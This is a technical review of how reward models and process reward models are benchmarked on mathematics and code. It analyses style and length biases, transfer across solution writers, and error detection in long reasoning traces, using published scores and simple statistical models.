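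A simple model puts the two tests on one scale. Suppose the scores of correct solutions are normally distributed with mean $d$, those of wrong solutions with mean 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The chance of winning a single pair is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, and the chance of beating nine wrong solutions at once is

$$\int \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A reward model that wins 95% of single pairs would beat nine rivals 77% of the time, with no change of style at all. A score of 30% against nine rivals corresponds to winning about 73% of single pairs. So the like-for-like drop is from 95% to about 73%, which is still large but much less than the raw numbers suggest.

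The follow-up by Kim and colleagues (2025) allows a more direct check. They ran 14 open reward models through 16 test designs built on the same 500 MATH problems. The designs varied who wrote the correct solution, who wrote the wrong ones and how many solutions competed. For PRMs, they combined the step scores with a geometric mean so that extra steps wouldn't by themselves lower the score. These averages come from their published scores for each model.

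| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | Chance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One, by GPT-4 | 50% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One, by GPT-4 | 50% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One, from a pool of models | 50% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine, from a pool of models | 10% | 24.2% |

The first row uses RewardBench's design and the last uses RewardMATH's. Of the 51-point difference between them, about 11 points come from changing who wrote the solutions and about 40 from adding eight more rival solutions. Under the simple model, reward models that win 64.4% of single pairs would score about 20% against nine rivals. They scored 24.2%, so the drop from adding rivals needs no further explanation from style.

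The choice of writers still matters. Kim and colleagues (2025) also measured how useful each reward model was in practice. They took the solution it scored highest, out of up to 1,024 written by a 7-billion-parameter model, and recorded how far these picks fell short of what the scores implied. Results on the human-against-GPT-4 pairs explained 3% of the variation in this measure across reward models. Rewriting the correct solution raised that to 18%, taking the wrong solutions from a pool of models raised it to 82%, and adding the other eight wrong solutions raised it to 94%. Changing the writers barely affected the average score but made the test far better at distinguishing good reward models from bad ones. With only 14 reward models, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the jump from 3% to 82% is hard to attribute to chance.

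### Human style helps some reward models and hurts others

The average changes so little because the effects on individual reward models cancel out. In the table below, the first two columns differ only in who wrote the correct solution, and so do the last two.

| Reward model | Human vs GPT-4 | Rewrite vs GPT-4 | Human vs pool | Rewrite vs pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 50.6% |
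| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89.3% | 98.6% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B (PRM) | 81.4% | 68.7% | 64.7% | 48.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B (PRM) | 14.8% | 38.8% | 32.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

The OASST model scores 95.1% on RewardBench's pairs but only 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrites the correct solutions and nothing else changes. Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to a length bias. GRM-Llama3 has a different problem. It ranks human solutions above GPT-4's in 89.3% of pairs but above the pool's wrong solutions in only 27.8%, so it probably penalizes that version of GPT-4's style even more than it penalizes terse proofs. Its 98.6% in the second column is as misleading as OASST's 95.1% in the first. Having a model rewrite the human solution does not remove the style difference if that model writes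 differently from the one that wrote the wrong solution.

When the rewrite replaced the human solution in the comparison with the pool, accuracy rose for seven of the 14 reward models and fell for the other seven. The changes ranged from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 41, with an average of 0.3. Many of the models are sensitive to the difference between the two versions, but in opposite directions, so it is wrong to say that reward models generally underrate human solutions.

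The ReasonEval result most closely matches the worry about unfamiliar styles. ReasonEval was trained on PRM800K, and the wrong solutions in the first column come from PRM800K's own writer. In about 85% of pairs, it scored the wrong solution in the familiar style higher than the correct human one. A Llemma PRM trained on part of PRM800K chose the correct solution in 29.1% of the same pairs, and these two models had the lowest scores of the 14. Familiarity may be the reason, but the PRM800K labels favor easily checked steps and may also have led both models to mark down skipped algebra. Math-Shepherd, which also learned from model-written solutions but with rollout labels, did better with the human solutions than with the rewrites. This fits the labels explanation somewhat better, though the three PRMs differ in too many other ways to settle it.

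Changing the writer shifted the Qwen PRM's results by only about one point in either comparison. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM was similarly stable, at 79.9% and 80.0% against GPT-4, and 87.1% and 86.1% against the pool. These two were also the best of the 14 by a wide margin at picking correct solutions in best-of-64. Neither was trained to judge mathematics on terse human proofs, as far as their documented training data shows, so an unfamiliar style does not necessarily distort the scores of a reward model that can evaluate the argument.

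A smaller study, *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested several reward models to choose one for selecting training data. Each reward model scored the GSM8K reference solutions and a language model's solutions to the same problems. The best, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored a wrong model solution above the reference in 3.11% of cases on GSM8K and 2.76% on a sample of 4,919 problems from the harder MetaMathQA collection.

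These rates appear to be shares of all problems, including those the language model solved, so they probably understate how often a wrong solution outscores the reference. If the solutions came from a model like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solves 76.1% of GSM8K, only about 24% of them would be wrong, and roughly 13% of the wrong ones would outscore the reference. Dokmeci and colleagues also counted how often a correct model solution scored above or below the reference. That comparison is better for studying style because both answers are right, but they chose their reward model by its errors on wrong solutions.

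### RM-Bench and its grid

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead used only model-written solutions in *RM-Bench*. GPT-4o wrote a correct and a wrong solution to each problem, then produced each one in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The benchmark has 529 mathematics problems from MATH and 228 programming problems. Within each style, the correct and wrong mathematics solutions have nearly the same average length: 319 and 321 tokens for the concise ones, 500 and 504 for the detailed plain-text ones, and 720 for both with Markdown. Picking the shorter or longer solution therefore gains little when both are in the same style.

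The reward model compares every version of the correct solution with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per problem. Liu, Yao and colleagues group these comparisons into three splits.

| Correct solution | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

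The correct solution is more elaborate than the wrong one on the easy split and less elaborate on the hard split. A reward model that ignored presentation would do equally well on the easy, normal and hard splits. One that scored only presentation and favoured elaborate solutions would get 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

On the hard split for mathematics, 26 of the 36 reward models tested scored below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. For code, 32 did. The highest-ranked model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

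A score below 50% on the hard split can't come from ignorance alone, because a reward model with no knowledge and no preference would score 50%. To see how much each contributes, treat the score difference between a correct and a wrong solution in the same style as normally distributed, with mean $g$ and a standard deviation of 1. If the more elaborate solution gets a bonus $b$, then

$$\text{easy}=\Phi(g+b),\qquad \text{normal}=\Phi(g),\qquad \text{hard}=\Phi(g-b)$$

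The normal split gives $g$. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the easy and hard accuracies and halving the difference gives $b$. This treats all style differences as equal, so $b$ is an average. The accuracies below are the published results for mathematics, and the last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | $g$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
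| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B, trained on Chatbot Arena | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 44.5% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 0.06 | −0.20 |

Skywork and InternLM2-20B distinguish correct from wrong solutions about equally well when the style is fixed. Skywork's style bonus is twice its correctness gap, while InternLM2-20B's is close to zero. The Tulu model, which was trained on people's votes between chatbot replies, has a large style bonus and almost no ability to judge the mathematics.

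A score on the hard split can be misleading on its own. SOLAR scores 60.0% there because it slightly favors plain solutions, which lowers its score on the easy split. Of the ten reward models that scored above 50% on hard mathematics, seven were below 56% on the normal split, and six of those seven did better on hard than on easy. Only three of the 36 models combined a hard score above 50% with reasonable accuracy on the normal split (at least 56%), and two of them were the InternLM2 models.

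Even those two models were not free of style preferences in general. InternLM2-7B scored 67.0% on hard mathematics but 22.8% on hard code, where its normal accuracy was 50.0%, or chance. It mostly resisted the influence of presentation when it could judge the content, but relied on presentation when it couldn't. The theory of the pairwise loss would predict this, since a style bonus grows when the model trains on pairs it can't otherwise tell apart.

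One proposed remedy is to have a reward model give separate scores for correctness and verbosity, as Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness score tracked correctness for safety questions, where one reply refuses and the other complies. For mathematics and code, the scores of correct and wrong solutions overlapped heavily. Nemotron is by far the largest model in the comparison, at 340 billion parameters, so size alone didn't solve the problem in 2024.

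RM-Bench's main results don't include PRMs, but Kim and colleagues (2025) tested five PRMs on their own version of its grid. Averaged over all nine cells, the PRMs scored from 56.4% (ReasonEval) to 79.3% (Skywork's), while the nine other reward models scored from 59.0% to 78.3%. These averages can't be compared with the original ones because the new version seems to be easier (InternLM2-7B scores 78.3% on it and 71.4% on the original). They also don't separate the hard split from the rest.

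The two teams disagree about how useful the grid is. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested four reward models and found that the performance of language models trained with them had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench results and 0.21 with RewardBench results. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that their version of the grid explained 41% of the variation in their practical measure, about half as much as a single pair with a wrong solution from the pool explained. They conclude that restyling one model's solution adds too little variety. The two findings are compatible if the grid is good at diagnosing one bias but is a mediocre measure of overall quality, as its design suggests.

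### Newer reward models and newer tests

The RM-Bench scores above are from 2024 and do not describe current reward models. Under RewardMATH's design, the clearest improvement by early 2025 came from PRMs built for mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones on 59.4% of problems, and Skywork's PRM did so on 55.1%. The best of the nine other reward models reached 37.3%. Under the normal model above, 59.4% corresponds to scoring the correct solution higher in nearly 90% of single pairs, close to the Qwen model's actual 88.9%.

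Part of this progress comes from models being better at mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their accuracy on MATH and their performance as judges on RewardMATH. Eight models from two families is a small sample, and larger models tend to do better at everything. Still, so strong a correlation would be surprising if low RewardMATH scores mostly reflected how solutions were presented.

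Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) report in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that language models acting as judges already agree with the original RewardBench's reference labels close to 100% of the time on some subsets, which leaves little to measure. For a harder mathematics test, they took the 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o failed and paired each reference solution with GPT-4o's wrong one. The correct solution is again the one in the human style, so the test can't separate a preference for correct solutions from a preference for that style.

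*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original benchmark with new prompts written by people, while most benchmarks reuse prompts from existing tests. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. That drop covers all subjects and reflects both harder content and changes in the test itself, so it doesn't measure style sensitivity in mathematics.

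A more relevant paper, *Reward Auditor* (2025), tests whether perturbing a benchmark's items makes a reward model's judgements significantly worse. The reward models were generally robust on the mathematics parts of both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. More weaknesses appeared on RewardBench 2, notably in InternLM2-20B and in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor to the model that did so badly on the hard split. Robustness here means that the judgements don't deteriorate, so a reward model that is right 60% of the time before and after the perturbation would pass. The finding is therefore consistent with the low RM-Bench scores, and it doesn't show that newer models have improved on them. None of these tests includes a reward model released in 2026.

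### What is missing from the pairs

The two solutions in every human-against-model pair differ in more than style. One is right and the other is wrong, and they often use different methods and leave out different things. GPT-4o's rewrites narrow the gap, but they may also fill in a skipped justification and so improve the argument as well as change its presentation. ReasonEval's 28-point gain from the rewrites could be partly a fair reward for more complete solutions.

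RM-Bench controls much better for who wrote the solution, but it varies only length and Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues mention other preferences that it doesn't cover, such as one reward model's strong bias toward code without explanation. Its styles also stay close to what chat models normally write. The concise solutions average 319 tokens, about 100 more than the human ones that Kim's group measured, and none of the styles resembles a thinking trace. The restyled versions also don't match exactly in content. Removing the Markdown was meant to preserve the content but cut the average length by almost a third, and the concise versions are summaries that may drop a step. Tests that edit one input at a time, such as *reWordBench* by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, allow tighter control over what changes.

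The benchmarks also lack wrong solutions written by people, which better editing wouldn't fix. They contain only correct solutions by people, but both correct and wrong solutions by models. A low score for correct human solutions could therefore come from a level shift or from a weaker ability to find mistakes in terse proofs. Pairs of correct and wrong human solutions to the same problem would distinguish the two causes, and marked exam papers contain plenty of them.

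## Comparisons across model families, sizes and patterns of reasoning

In practice, a PRM mostly scores step-by-step solutions from other language models, often models that contributed nothing to its training data. Training a separate PRM for each model is expensive, so developers hope that one PRM will work for many models.

### New questions, same writer

The early evidence was encouraging. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 224 questions (the counts for the separate exams add up to 234) from AP calculus, chemistry and physics exams and AMC competitions, all released after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data. Given 100 solutions per question, the process reward model (PRM) picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model (ORM). Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer without a reward model, got 61.3%.

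The PRM beat majority voting on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP subjects and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions, where the ORM scored 49.1% and majority voting scored 32.8%.

This test changed only the questions. The same model wrote these solutions and the PRM800K solutions, and the team had fine-tuned it to put each step on a new line. The result is therefore little evidence of how the PRM would score solutions by other writers, and Lightman and colleagues claimed only that the PRM tolerates "a modest amount" of distribution shift.

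*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reports that a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit on PaLM 2 solutions, even with plain best-of-N. This may be because PaLM 2's solutions differ from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, but that is only a hypothesis. PRM800K's labels can't be the whole problem, because the Qwen team's PRM trained on that dataset selected among Qwen solutions almost as well as its PRM trained on rollouts.

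### One problem, three approaches

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* traces the difficulty to differences in how models reason. Its main example is the task of finding the largest of five different numbers whose pairwise sums are 101 to 109 and 111. The answer is 57. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model set up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tried cases in a short chain of reasoning and got the wrong answer.

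The diagnosis is plausible, but the example can't establish it because the small model's solution is wrong as well as unusual, so a good PRM should score it low anyway. The paper doesn't measure how scores change from one writer to another. Its proposed remedy, showing the PRM similar solved problems, did improve error detection, but those examples could help a PRM for reasons unrelated to style.

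### Transfer tests from 2024

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* reports measurements for PRMs trained from Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by one of two models. The PRMs were then used to select among solutions by the same model or a stronger one. These are the results on the 500 MATH test problems.

| Writer being scored | Writer of the training data | No selection | Best of 64 | Gain |
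|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same | 29.4% | 41.3% | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same | 42.8% | 53.5% | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0% | 57.0% | 6.0 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2% | 70.4% | 4.2 |

The gains roughly halve with unfamiliar writers, partly because those writers had less room to improve. Selection fixed 17% and 19% of the failures for the familiar writers and about 12% for each of the unfamiliar ones, a smaller difference than the raw gains suggest. The experiment lacks an important control, a PRM trained on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's own solutions, so it's unclear how much any PRM could have improved that model's results.

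The ORM transferred less well. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's solutions to GSM8K problems, its accuracy peaked at 89.1% with 8 candidates and fell to 88.1% with 64, about the same as with no selection. On Mistral's solutions, which it was built for, its accuracy kept rising up to 64 candidates. A few wrong solutions with very high scores would produce such a decline.

The paper blames the PRM's smaller gains on labels that are too low for a stronger writer. Its own labelling method allows a rough check. If a share $q$ of the completions succeed, the label is

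$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-q+q\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

With $\eta=2$, the value used for Mistral's data, a step from which Mistral reaches the correct answer 25% of the time gets a label of 0.48 instead of 0.25. If the paper's explanation is right, these optimistic labels should help more on solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, the stronger model, than on Mistral's own. But they beat ordinary soft labels by 1.6 points on both. Both gaps are small and noisy, so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

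Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, tested three writers with very different accuracy. Their "implicit" PRM needs no step labels. They fine-tune a language model on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, and the reward for a step $s_t$ is how much more probable the tuned model finds it than a reference model does:

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_t\mid q,s_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t\mid q,s_{<t})}$$

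Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated all of this PRM's training solutions, eight for each of 33,000 problems. The table gives best-of-64 accuracy on MATH for two versions of the PRM, one trained on pairs of solutions and one on single solutions. It also includes two PRMs from the open RLHFlow project, which share a base model but differ in which model wrote their training solutions.

| Scorer | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
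|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Implicit PRM, pairs | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% |
| Implicit PRM, single solutions | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.4% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 30.2% | 50.6% | 71.2% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2% | 55.8% | 73.0% |

The version trained on pairs gained the most on Mistral, whose solutions were least like its training data, and fixed between 21% and 25% of the failures for each of the three models that wrote solutions. It therefore shows no advantage on writing that resembles its training data. The version trained on single solutions transferred less well to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where its accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates to 67.2% with 64.

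The untrained model reveals more about style because its score is just the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives to each step. Without training on right and wrong solutions, this score mostly measures how familiar the text is. It did nearly as well as the trained PRM on the larger Llama's solutions (71.0% against 72.2%) but much worse on Mistral's (18.4% against 28.8%). Familiarity seems to go along with correctness when a closely related model wrote the solution, so a scorer that relied on it could do well in tests within one model family and badly elsewhere.

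The RLHFlow PRMs come closest to a fair test of the training writer. Both average 49.1% over all the writers and sample sizes that Yuan and colleagues tried, yet the one trained on Mistral data is 5.0 points better on Mistral and 5.2 points worse on the smaller Llama. For two PRMs $A$ and $B$ and two writers 1 and 2, where $a_{A1}$ is the accuracy of $A$ on writer 1, the effect of the match between PRM and writer is

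$$\frac{(a_{A1}-a_{B1})-(a_{A2}-a_{B2})}{2}$$

This comparison cancels out any general superiority of one PRM and any general difference between the writers. The result is 5.1 points with the smaller Llama as the second writer and 3.4 with the larger one. With only 4 candidates, it shrinks to 2.4 points and zero, respectively. There is probably a real effect of a few points, but the estimate is imprecise with 500 problems. The labels also came from different completers.

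Yuan and colleagues also replaced half of their training solutions with ones from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. This did not help, as their published scores average 49.9% with the change and 50.4% without it. It is a weak test of stylistic diversity because the new solutions came from a model in the same family as the original one.

These 2024 results are dated. Newer models have replaced all of the writers and PRMs involved, and the strongest writer solved only 66% of the MATH problems on its own.

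### Good PRMs transfer better

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares seven open PRMs on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and concludes that PRMs are hard to generalise across the models that generate the solutions. On Llama's solutions, searches guided by Math-Shepherd's or RLHFlow's PRMs sometimes did worse than majority voting. With these PRMs, best-of-N usually beat search, probably because search acts on every misjudged step and can discard the right path early.

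The PRMs from Skywork and the Qwen team improved Llama's results substantially as the search grew, although neither company's documented training data includes solutions by Llama 3 models. The RLHFlow PRMs guided Llama poorly, even though they are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. Belonging to the same family as the model it guided was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a PRM to guide it well. PRMs that were better at finding errors in general tended to produce better results. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that the base model may also matter, as the best PRMs start from Qwen models specialised in mathematics.

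Some of the failures may have a stylistic cause. In one search by Llama, the RLHFlow PRM trained on Mistral data gave high scores to short, wrong solutions, while the one trained on DeepSeek data led the search to a longer, correct solution. The Mistral training solutions average 237 tokens and the DeepSeek ones 333. A preference for short solutions could have come from the model that wrote the training data, though a single search is only anecdotal evidence.

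### From mathematics to code

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues varied the subject matter instead. They trained one PRM on mathematics and one on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and used them to select programs written by three Qwen models on four coding benchmarks. On average across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the mathematics PRM raised accuracy by 4.7 points and the code PRM by 3.8. The mathematics PRM did better in eight combinations and tied in two.

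This is good transfer across a large shift in questions, but all the writers and both PRMs belong to the Qwen family. The code PRM may also have had worse labels, because language models labelled all of the code data, while the mathematics data drew partly on human labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on mathematics is better than training on code for judging code.

Chen and colleagues then asked what the selected solutions have in common. For each solution, they calculated how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ of a reference model $F$ contributes to its output,

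$$A_i=\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

and compared the resulting vectors. Mathematics and code solutions in general had a similarity of 26.75. For the solutions that the two PRMs selected, it was 30.95. Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs prefer similar underlying patterns of reasoning in both subjects, and they show an example where solutions that rethink an earlier step score higher.

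This result would be expected if PRMs reward familiar patterns, but a simpler explanation is that PRMs tend to select correct solutions, which may resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Comparing the selected solutions with randomly chosen correct ones would separate the two explanations. The measurement also doesn't directly capture familiarity, because it compares selected solutions with each other, not with the PRMs' training data.

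### Different kinds of reasoning step

In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) split reasoning into six kinds of step and tested error detection in each. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write solutions with every step labelled by kind, and kept the solutions that had correct answers and steps approved by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then inserted one of 20 types of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the results, leaving 2,995 flawed solutions.

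The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50. The values below are simple averages over the error types in each group. The language model o3-mini, prompted to act as a critic, is included for comparison.

| Kind of step | Average position of first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Math-Shepherd | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 1.5 | 60 | 53 | 65 |
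| Splitting it into parts | 3.0 | 57 | 58 | 65 |
| Gathering relevant facts | 3.1 | 59 | 58 | 67 |
| Deducing a conclusion | 5.4 | 71 | 66 | 79 |
| Checking earlier steps | 6.9 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Combining conclusions | 7.2 | 79 | 67 | 81 |

All three do worst on the first three kinds. Li and colleagues suspect that PRM training data contains too few such steps and consists mostly of deduction. However, errors also come earliest in those three kinds, which leaves more wrong steps after them (4.2 wrong steps on average when the error is in restating the problem, 2.0 when it is in combining conclusions). A PRM that tends to approve steps would lose more points on those solutions whatever kind of reasoning they contain. Inserting different kinds of error at the same position would show how much of the gap is due to the kind of step.

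The PRMs also differ in when they flag errors. Qwen's tends to flag them too late, while Math-Shepherd's tends to flag them too early, often marking correct opening steps as wrong. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM is the extreme case, recognising 93.0% of the wrong steps but only 22.7% of the correct ones. It did well in best-of-N and guided search elsewhere, so the problem here may be that its scores are too low overall, not that it ranks poorly.

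Some of the errors are debatable because the benchmark counts redundant steps as wrong. These steps were among the hardest to detect. A redundant but true statement is a flaw of presentation, so it is reasonable for a PRM trained to predict correctness to accept it.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Differences in the writers' accuracy can easily look like effects of style. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Keeping only the solutions it accepts raises a writer's accuracy from 10% to 25%, from 60% to 82%, or from 90% to 96%. The gains are 15, 22 and 6 points, although the verifier treats all three writers identically. The relative reduction in error rate also varies, from 17% to 64%, so adjusting for each writer's room to improve doesn't solve the problem.

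In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both as writers and as generative verifiers, on 2,347 mathematics problems and on problems in other subjects. For each writer and problem, they sampled four correct and four wrong solutions where possible, and they reported the verifiers' accuracy on each group separately. Stronger writers' mistakes were much harder to detect, while their correct solutions were only slightly easier to recognise. Whether verifiers recognised correct solutions depended mainly on the difficulty of the problem.

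Even with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a PRM can do worse on a stronger model's solutions because that model's mistakes are subtler. Subtler mistakes, rather than an unfamiliar style, could account for some of the loss on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and OpenMath2.

A fair comparison would give every PRM the same problems, with the same mix of correct and wrong solutions from each writer, and match the mistakes for subtlety as far as possible. The PRMs would share a base model, a labelling method and an amount of training data, and differ only in whose solutions they learned from. All solutions would be split into steps in the same way, and the step scores combined by the same rule. Each PRM would score solutions from every writer, as in the RLHFlow comparison. If the labels came from rollouts, the same completer would have to label both training sets to avoid adding a writer shift.

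## Long thinking traces: scores, guided generation and the inside of a reward model

Most of the solutions in these comparisons were short and fairly direct. Developers also want to score the thinking traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, to choose training data or to steer a model as it generates a trace. These traces often contain abandoned lines of reasoning.

In a physics example from *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two capacitors are connected in series and the problem is to find the percentage error in the stored energy. The thinking trace first combines the two tolerances as the root of the summed squares, which gives an error of 4.33 picofarads in the total capacitance. It then uses a different formula, gets 6 picofarads and calculates the answer, 1.3%, from that. The final response includes the 6 but not the 4.33. Both formulas are accepted ways of combining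 errors, so the 4.33 line is defensible even though it is inconsistent with the answer, and it isn't obvious what score a PRM should give it.

### Choosing training data by score

Zou's team first tested whether a PRM's scores could distinguish the output of two models. They took 1,000 problems from s1K, a curated set for training reasoning models, with one trace per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They scored every paragraph with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and averaged the results to get a score for each trace. On the thinking traces, the two models' scores overlapped heavily, though R1's were higher on average and more of them exceeded 0.6. The scores separated more clearly when the PRM scored only the final responses.

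Zou and colleagues' comparison can't establish their conclusion that PRMs struggle to separate good thinking traces from bad ones, because it has no correctness labels and uses the source model as a stand-in for quality. If both models solved most of the problems, even a perfect PRM would give their traces overlapping scores. The scores for final responses separate more clearly, but this could be because PRMs give higher scores to R1's style of writing up answers.

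In their second, more informative experiment, four PRMs each ranked 59,000 Gemini traces, and the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the top 1,000 from each ranking. They compared the results with those from 1,000 random traces and from the human-curated s1K set. The last column below gives the total number of correct answers on all four tests, which have 758 questions combined.

| How the 1,000 traces were chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH (500) | GPQA-Diamond | Correct of 758 |
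|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% | 422 |
| Math-Shepherd | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% | 411 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% | 442 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% | 458 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% | 481 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B, final responses only | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% | 489 |
| By people (s1K) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% | 496 |

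AIME 2024, a competition paper, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Math-Shepherd and Skywork did worse than random choice by a single question. The 500 MATH problems are a better guide. On them, the 72-billion-parameter PRM beat random choice by 43 questions, so its scores for thinking traces were informative. The set it selected did worse than the human-curated one by 15 questions out of 758 and matched it on AIME 2024, although Zou and colleagues write that every PRM-selected set did significantly worse.

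Scoring the final responses instead of the thinking traces led to eight more questions answered correctly. One would expect a gain if thinking traces confuse the PRM, but this one is far too small to show that they do. The choice of PRM mattered much more than whether it scored the traces or the responses.

This use of the scores is also more demanding than best-of-N, because it compares traces across different problems. A PRM that gives higher scores to traces for easy problems would fill the training set with easy problems, even if it ranked the solutions to each problem perfectly. The people who built s1K may have chosen harder and more varied problems, so their small advantage could come from the problems rather than from better judgement of the traces.

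### Finding the faulty part of a thinking trace

A direct test needs people to mark the errors in thinking traces. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, DeltaBench, with 1,236 traces by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging 4,418 tokens each. The problems cover mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning.

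The team first split the traces at blank lines, as most PRMs do. This produced so many steps, many of them trivial, that people could hardly label them, so the team had GPT-4 group the steps into sections that each dealt with one sub-task, about 16 per trace. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects then judged every section, including those after the first error, so DeltaBench does not follow the first-error convention.

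He and colleagues flagged a section as faulty if its PRM score was more than one standard deviation below the overall mean. They also tried a cut-off at the lowest 5% of scores. The last column shows how often the lowest-scoring section in a trace was faulty, which requires no cut-off.

| PRM | F1, standard-deviation cut-off | F1, 5% cut-off | Lowest-scored section is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 29.2 | 46.5 | 49.2% |
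| Qwen, 72B | 26.4 | 40.4 | 41.1% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 12.0 | 30.9 | 12.6% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 9.5 | 29.7 | 9.0% |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 3.1 | 24.5 | 31.9% |
| Skywork, 7B | 2.2 | 23.5 | 31.6% |

He and colleagues prefer the first cut-off, because the second inflates every PRM's score by forcing it to flag a fixed share. But a PRM's F1 depends so much on the cut-off that the last column is easier to interpret. If a trace has one or two faulty sections out of 16, a random guess would hit one 6% to 13% of the time. The Skywork PRMs look useless in the first column, yet they found a faulty section in almost a third of the traces. The RLHFlow PRMs have higher F1 scores but did little better than guessing. Neither F1 column is comparable with ProcessBench scores, because ProcessBench defines F1 differently.

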